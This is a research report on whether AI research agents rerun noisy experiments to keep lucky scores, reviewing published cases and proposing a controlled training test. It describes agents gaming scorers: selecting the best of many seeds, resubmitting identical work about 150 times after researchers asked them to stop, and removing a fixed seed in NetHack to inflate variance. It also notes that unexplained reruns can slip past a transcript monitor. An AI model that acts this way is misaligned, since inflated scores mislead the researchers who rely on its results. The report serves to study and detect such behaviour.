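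But more replication isn't always better. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave agents 60 noisy measurements to find the best candidate. Across 15 test conditions, the agents used 75% to 96% of their measurements on candidates they had already measured, including a reference whose score they had been given. The repeats helped them choose well among the candidates they had tested, but they tested so few that they did worse than a simple scripted rule that used a quarter of its measurements on repeats. For agents like these, a small penalty on repeats might improve the research as well as discourage rerunning until lucky.

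## What research agents have done, and how to test for the effect of training

Research agents sometimes rerun a noisy experiment and keep the luckiest score, at least when they are told to raise that score. It is much less clear whether training taught them to do this. In the published cases, researchers used general-purpose models as released, without training them on the task. Most systems that do train on experiment scores give the agent no opportunity to rerun an experiment.

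### Agents told to raise a noisy score

Wen and colleagues scored their nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 meant that the strong model was no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it was as good as a model trained on the true labels. In what the researchers call an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best score to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. The researchers, none of whom had predicted this, don't report how many agents did it or how often.

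This loop can achieve more than plain rerunning, because a model that is truly better may pass on some of its advantage. In the earlier example with equal amounts of lasting and measurement noise, the best-scoring of eight models was truly 0.70 points better than average. If each generation of eight inherited the previous generation's full lead, five generations would raise the true score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.1 for picking the best of forty models from a single generation. Inheritance is probably partial in practice. But even a real gain defeats the purpose of this task, which was to train the strong model without the true labels, because the scores used for selection depend on those labels.

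A method can use many seeds without relying on luck. One of the project's best methods, with a score of 0.93, trains models with 16 seeds and averages their predictions after removing outliers. This is legitimate because it doesn't use the models' test scores, but an auditor who only counted seeds would flag it.

In an August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and flattery in small language models. Each method trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scored the result, and a leaderboard ranked all methods. After the runs, a monitor read the agents' transcripts for 1,601 methods, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), and in 26 of these the agent had rerun unchanged work in the hope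 of a better score. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the same total and percentage. One agent called its reruns replication and reasoned that they were the rational move because it faced "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Only one of the 39 reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already effective. None became the method that the researchers reported. This fits the small gain expected from rerunning, which isn't enough to move a method from far down the leaderboard to the top.

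Reruns made up 1.6% of all methods, which seems low for a leaderboard that rewards the best score. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Progress was then slow for a long time, which is when reruns are most attractive, so an agent trying only to maximise its best score would presumably have made many more of them. The count may be low partly because the monitor missed some. It could easily detect a rerun if the agent wrote that it was hoping for a better score, but a rerun with no stated reason looks like replication.

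It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were breaking a rule. Their briefing covered the rules of a monitor that checks code before training, but the three constraints listed for that monitor concern training data. The ban on picking the best of many seeds appears in the instructions for the monitor that read the transcripts afterwards. If the agents never saw the ban, the 26 cases show a tendency to pick the best seed rather than disobedience.

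*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes much heavier rerunning. In each of its three case studies, several Claude agents worked on a task for hours, submitted results to be scored by a hidden metric, and saw the scores on a leaderboard. The first task was to teach a model sets of made-up concepts. One agent concluded that the score differences among its best configurations were mostly noise, then made at least ten nearly identical submissions in a row. When the researchers asked about its goal, it said that only its highest score would count and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition. The researcher in charge, who knew the task well, did not notice that the submissions were nearly identical.

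In another task, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions have spread to AI safety researchers, and language models judged the result. One part of the scoring gave the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. That gap is nearly two-thirds of the range across all drafts, 3.0 to 7.33. All the agents ended up submitting the same text repeatedly, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

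The researchers told the agents to stop and try new things, changed the scoring weights, and supplied their own draft for the agents to build on. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. A second attempt with a different Claude model, more time and no interventions had much the same result. One agent called an identical resubmission a "near-zero-downside probe", which is accurate if the best score counts and resubmitting isn't penalized.

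The agents were originally instructed to maximise the score, so the later requests conflicted with their instructions. The Arcadia team adds that the task may have encouraged bad behaviour, because it fixed the conclusion in advance and required arguments for only one side.

Arcadia's remaining task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) that survives further training. The agents reached the top of the metric almost at once, so a rerun could not have raised their score. They designed harder tests for themselves, and the researchers consider this by far their most successful run. The result fits the view that agents rerun when luck can still raise the score, although the task differed from the rest in many other ways.

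A commenter on these case studies described a personal project in which a Claude model wrote a program that redraws images as polygons. The instructions said the true goal was the score on a hidden test set and required 20 submissions, each of which returned a score on separate validation images. The last 13 submissions were versions of one algorithm with different seeds. Changing the seed did little for the stated goal, because a seed that happens to suit the validation images need not suit any others. The required number of submissions may partly explain the repetition, since an agent that had run out of ideas still had to submit something.

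An agent can also increase the noise. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, describes exploits that its developers found while building it. In a task based on the video game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed random seed after recognising that more variable scores improved its chance of getting a very high one. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its mean was 484. The developers revised or excluded the affected tasks.

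| Task | What another try required | Extent of rerunning |
|---|---|---|
| Training a strong model on weak labels | A training run of less than two hours | At least one agent, no count |
| Reducing alignment failures | About 30 minutes of training, or perhaps only a new scoring | 26 of 1,601 methods |
| Teaching made-up concepts | A near-copy of a configuration | One agent, at least ten submissions |
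| Redrawing images as polygons | The same algorithm with a new seed | 13 of 20 submissions |
| Writing a blog post | The same text again | All agents |

Rerunning was most common where another try required almost no resources, as the stopping rule predicts. The second row is uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe its cases both as resubmitting an unchanged method and as rerunning the same model, and some may not have involved new training.

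This pattern is weak evidence about how the ease of rerunning affects agents, because the tasks also used different models, instructions and time limits. The task in the blog post had the noisiest scorer as well as the easiest reruns, and it offered no obvious way to make progress. Chen and colleagues' figure comes from a monitor that read every transcript, whereas the other cases were described because somebody found them striking.

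The scoring rule differed too. In Prime Intellect's speedrun, where the mean of all runs counted, an agent dismissed trying a new seed as a lottery and moved on. Arcadia's agents, competing for the highest single score, also used the word "lottery" but kept rerunning. This suggests that agents work out from the rules whether a rerun will help them, which they could do without having trained on experiment scores.

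### Evidence from training runs

Si and colleagues trained a model directly on the results of its ideas, so their experiment is one of the closest to the situation this report covers. An idea whose code failed earned a reward of 0. The model could not keep the better of two scores, so it could not gain by repeating an idea until it got lucky. Even so, training on the pre-training task made it repeat two simple changes in most of its proposals.

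The likely reason is that familiar ideas rarely fail. The unmodified program would have earned a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran successfully had earned exactly that, the average reward of 0.194 at the start would mean that 63% of ideas ran successfully, and 0.246 at the end would mean 80%. Fewer failures could therefore explain the whole improvement. Consistent with this, Si and colleagues found that ideas that followed long reasoning ran successfully less often, and that the model's reasoning became shorter during training. They also tried penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first rounds.

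An auditor who finds more repetition after training should therefore not assume that luck is the cause. The repetition can still give readers of the results lucky scores. If sixty ideas in a round are copies of one another, the best would score about 2.3 standard deviations above their mean, even though the model gained nothing from picking it.

Research on tool use offers a rougher comparison, since it tracks how often a model takes an optional action when the reward depends on the final answer. *OpenThinkIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to answer questions about charts with the help of tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no penalty for using a tool. Within 300 training steps, the model's tool calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12, while its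 accuracy rose.

Training can also have the opposite effect. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO to the same model merely prompted to use tools. The trained model made 1.13 tool calls per mathematics question instead of 0.62, and 2.54 instead of 1.49 on questions that required looking things up. Reinforcement learning may not account for the whole increase if the model first learned from examples of tool use, as in the paper's own method. The trained model was also far more accurate, so many of the extra calls may have been useful.

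The same kind of reward can make an action rarer or more common, apparently depending on whether the model already knows how to benefit from it. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only for accuracy often skipped its tools and guessed. But after a first stage that rewarded correct handling of the tools, tool calls typically became more frequent in a second stage that no longer rewarded them. When the researchers instead added a bonus for using tools, the model often gave its answer first and called the tools afterwards.

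Tool calls are an imperfect parallel to reruns, mainly because they help in a different way. A tool can supply information that improves the answer, such as a number read from a chart. Rerunning until lucky helps only because the agent can keep the best of several scores. The models in these studies can't do that, because they submit one answer without seeing its score first. A tool call can also do harm, for example by returning misleading text, but a free rerun can't lower the result if the best score counts. The fall in Su and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that free reruns would disappear in the same way.

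### What the evidence does not separate

The agents that reran noisy experiments could have come to do so in several ways. They may have reasoned from their instructions that only the best score counts and that another try carries no penalty, as their own explanations suggest. They may have learned the habit from text by human researchers, who also select favourable results. Or earlier reinforcement learning on tasks with noisy scores may have strengthened it. None of the published cases compares the same model before and after such training.

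Context alone can change the behaviour considerably. In Arcadia's second attempt at the blog post, one agent changed its behaviour twice while the model's parameters stayed the same. After restarting without its earlier conversation, it stopped resubmitting and began to collect data from a forum. When it later lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to trying to raise its score.

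No published experiment seems to have trained agents on their own experiment scores and measured how often they rerun unchanged code. The closest work studies other ways of exploiting a scorer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models whose training scorer was a language model that checked their answers against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers compared the scorer's verdicts with those of a stricter panel, looking only at criteria the scorer had newly marked as satisfied, to isolate what training was currently teaching. On medical questions with a weak scorer, about 39% of this new credit was wrong at first, and the figure rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training. The pattern was the same for three sizes of model.

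Training can therefore teach a model to exploit a scorer's errors more and more. But particular kinds of answers probably trigger most of these errors reliably, so a model can exploit them with a single submission. Rerunning, by contrast, exploits errors that change from one scoring to the next.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) is also about language-model judges, but part of its design would suit a study of reruns. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with strings that a judge might wrongly accept, such as "Thought process:". Each of the 14 kinds of string had a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and the researchers rotated the shares over three repetitions so that every kind had each share once. They gave a control model no such strings. This design lets researchers distinguish how well a loophole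 works from how often the model used it at the start.

### A test with a noiseless control

A direct test would train copies of one agent in environments that differ only in how much reward the agent can gain by rerunning code. The noise is easiest to control if the designer adds it. Most programs in Ning and colleagues' study would suit this design because they ran in seconds and had the same accuracy with every seed. The harness could score such a program on a large hidden test set and add a new random number, with standard deviation σ, each time the agent runs the code. The designer would then know the true score of every submission.

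In the control condition, the harness adds no noise, so unchanged code always gets the same score. Creating this control by fixing the seed of a scorer that tests only one random situation would be a mistake, because the agent could exploit that situation instead of noise. *EdgeBench* reports trying such a scorer for a simulated walking robot. One program reached 301.5 on the fixed seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials.

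Suppose the agent may rerun its method once after seeing the first score. The table shows how much the agent can gain at three levels of noise, with and without a 0.6-point penalty for the rerun. Under fresh-run scoring, the harness shows the agent the same noisy scores but computes the reward from a new run.

| Noise (σ) | Score that becomes the reward | Charge per rerun | Average gain from always rerunning | First scores after which a rerun pays |
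|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Best kept | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0 | Best kept | 0.6 | −0.60 | None |
| 1 | Best kept | 0 | +0.56 | All |
| 1 | Best kept | 0.6 | −0.04 | Lowest 36% |
| 3 | Best kept | 0 | +1.69 | All |
| 3 | Best kept | 0.6 | +1.09 | Lowest 69% |
| 1 or 3 | One fresh run | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 or 3 | One fresh run | 0.6 | −0.60 | None |

If training selects for rerunning until lucky, reruns should become more frequent in the third, fifth and sixth rows. In the fourth row, the agent should learn to rerun only after low scores. The rows with zero gain are the most useful controls, because the agent can rerun there as freely as in the third and fifth rows but doesn't benefit from it.

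Reinforcement learning gives different results from one attempt to the next, so each of the ten combinations in the table (the last two rows cover two each) would need three training runs, or 30 in total. A designer with less compute could start with σ = 3 and free reruns, and compare best-kept scoring with fresh-run scoring and with the noiseless control, which would take nine runs. If the algorithm divides rewards by the group's spread, the extra noise will speed up learning mainly while the agent's ideas still differ in quality.

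To give reinforcement learning some reruns to reinforce, the designer could follow *Which Loopholes Get Found?* and first fine-tune the starting model on its own transcripts, so that reruns appear in none, 1% or 4% of episodes. The added examples should show honest replication, with every score reported, so that any tendency to rerun after bad luck would have to come from reinforcement learning, not the examples. A few thousand episodes per training run should be enough if the agent's ideas differ by no more than a few standard deviations of the noise.

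The instructions should be the same in every condition and shouldn't explain how scores determine the reward. If an agent were told that the best score counts, it might rerun experiments from the first episode because it understood the rule. A later increase in rerunning could then simply mean that training had made it better at following instructions.

### Comparing checkpoints

The designer saves checkpoints during training and later tests them all on the same tasks, with the same noise and instructions and no further learning. Any difference between checkpoints then reflects a change in the policy. The first quantity to compare is the share of episodes in which the agent reruns unchanged code. Code should count as unchanged if only its comments, variable names or seeds differ, and reruns made by a loop inside a script should be included. Detecting an increase from 5% to 10% with the usual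 error rates takes about 580 episodes per checkpoint, while detecting an increase from 5% to 20% takes about 100.

Another measurement takes less compute because it needs no experiments. The designer prepares a transcript in which the agent has just finished a run, makes copies that differ only in the score, say 68, 70 and 72, and records what each checkpoint does next. Arcadia's researchers branch off an agent's conversation in a similar way, but they ask the agent about its goal. Recording the agent's next action avoids relying on its answer or asking questions that might suggest one.

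How an agent responds to a score helps to distinguish the two kinds of repetition. An agent that wants a lucky score has most reason to rerun after 68. An agent that wants to know the true score should rerun when the decision is close, whichever way the first result points. If the baseline is 70, an honest agent would therefore repeat the run that scored 70 more often than either of the others. Jain and Linares' harness similarly makes a second run when checking an effect only if the first is inconclusive.

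The second quantity is the gap between the score the agent keeps and the score of a fresh run of the same submission. With one run per episode, this gap averages zero. If the agent always makes a second run and keeps the better score, the gap averages 0.56σ, and about 130 submissions from each checkpoint are enough to detect the change. One evaluation per checkpoint would not be enough. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on a whole benchmark could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They recommend running each task several times and calculating the required number of runs in advance.

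The gap also allows the designer to estimate how much of an apparent improvement is luck. If training raises the average kept score by ΔR and the average fresh score by ΔF, the share due to luck is

$$1-\frac{\Delta F}{\Delta R}$$

If the kept score rises from 70.0 to 71.5 while the fresh score rises from 70.0 to 70.6, then 60% of the improvement in the kept score is luck. Some of that luck may come from trying more ideas rather than from rerunning, because picking the best-looking idea also inflates the score. The comparison should therefore use episodes with the same number of ideas.

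### Which results would confirm or refute selection

Selection for luck would be the best explanation if reruns became more frequent when the agent was rewarded for its best kept score on noisy experiments than in either control, and if the gap between kept and fresh-run scores widened at the same checkpoints. A penalty for each rerun should reduce the increase, and more noise should offset the penalty. The designer could then continue training the same agent with rewards based on fresh runs and a small penalty per rerun. If the earlier reward was maintaining the habit of rerunning, the habit should now decline. Without the penalty it might persist, because nothing would select against it.

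If reruns stayed rare when scores were noisy and only the best was kept, that would be evidence against selection, provided that training had a fair chance to reinforce them. To confirm that it did, the training log must show that the starting model reran experiments in some episodes and that those episodes earned more reward than others with similar first scores. If both conditions hold and reruns still don't increase when the training is repeated several times, the theory fails for that algorithm, model and length of training.

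If training increased reruns equally in all conditions, including the noiseless one, that would suggest a cause other than luck. The agent may have learned to fill its turns, or to prefer code that is known to work, as Si and colleagues' model probably did.

Reruns could also increase under both noisy scoring rules because they help the agent choose the better idea. Suppose the agent has two ideas whose true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and σ is also 1. Running each idea a second time and submitting the one with the higher mean raises the expected fresh score by 0.06 points. Under best-kept scoring, the same two extra runs raise the reward by about 0.50 points. A small increase in reruns under fresh-run scoring would therefore be a sign of honest replication, and the additional increase under best-kept scoring would measure the effect of luck.

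If the gap widens while reruns of unchanged code stay rare, the agent has probably found another way to collect lucky scores. It might be submitting near-copies, like the agent in Arcadia's first case study, or making its results more variable, like the NetHack agent.

The examination should also include tasks whose instructions state that only the average of fresh runs will count. An agent that reruns because it has reasoned about the rules should then stop picking its best score. If a late checkpoint still reruns after low scores and submits the highest, while the starting model does not, the agent has kept the habit in a setting where it does not increase its reward. In the polygon project, the agent's behaviour similarly did not match the stated goal, but there was no earlier checkpoint for comparison.

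An auditor who can't retrain the model can still run this test on the developer's saved checkpoints. A rise in reruns from earlier to later checkpoints would show that the agent's behaviour changed during training. To attribute the change to lucky scores, the auditor would also need checkpoints from a training run that used a noiseless scorer or fresh-run scoring.
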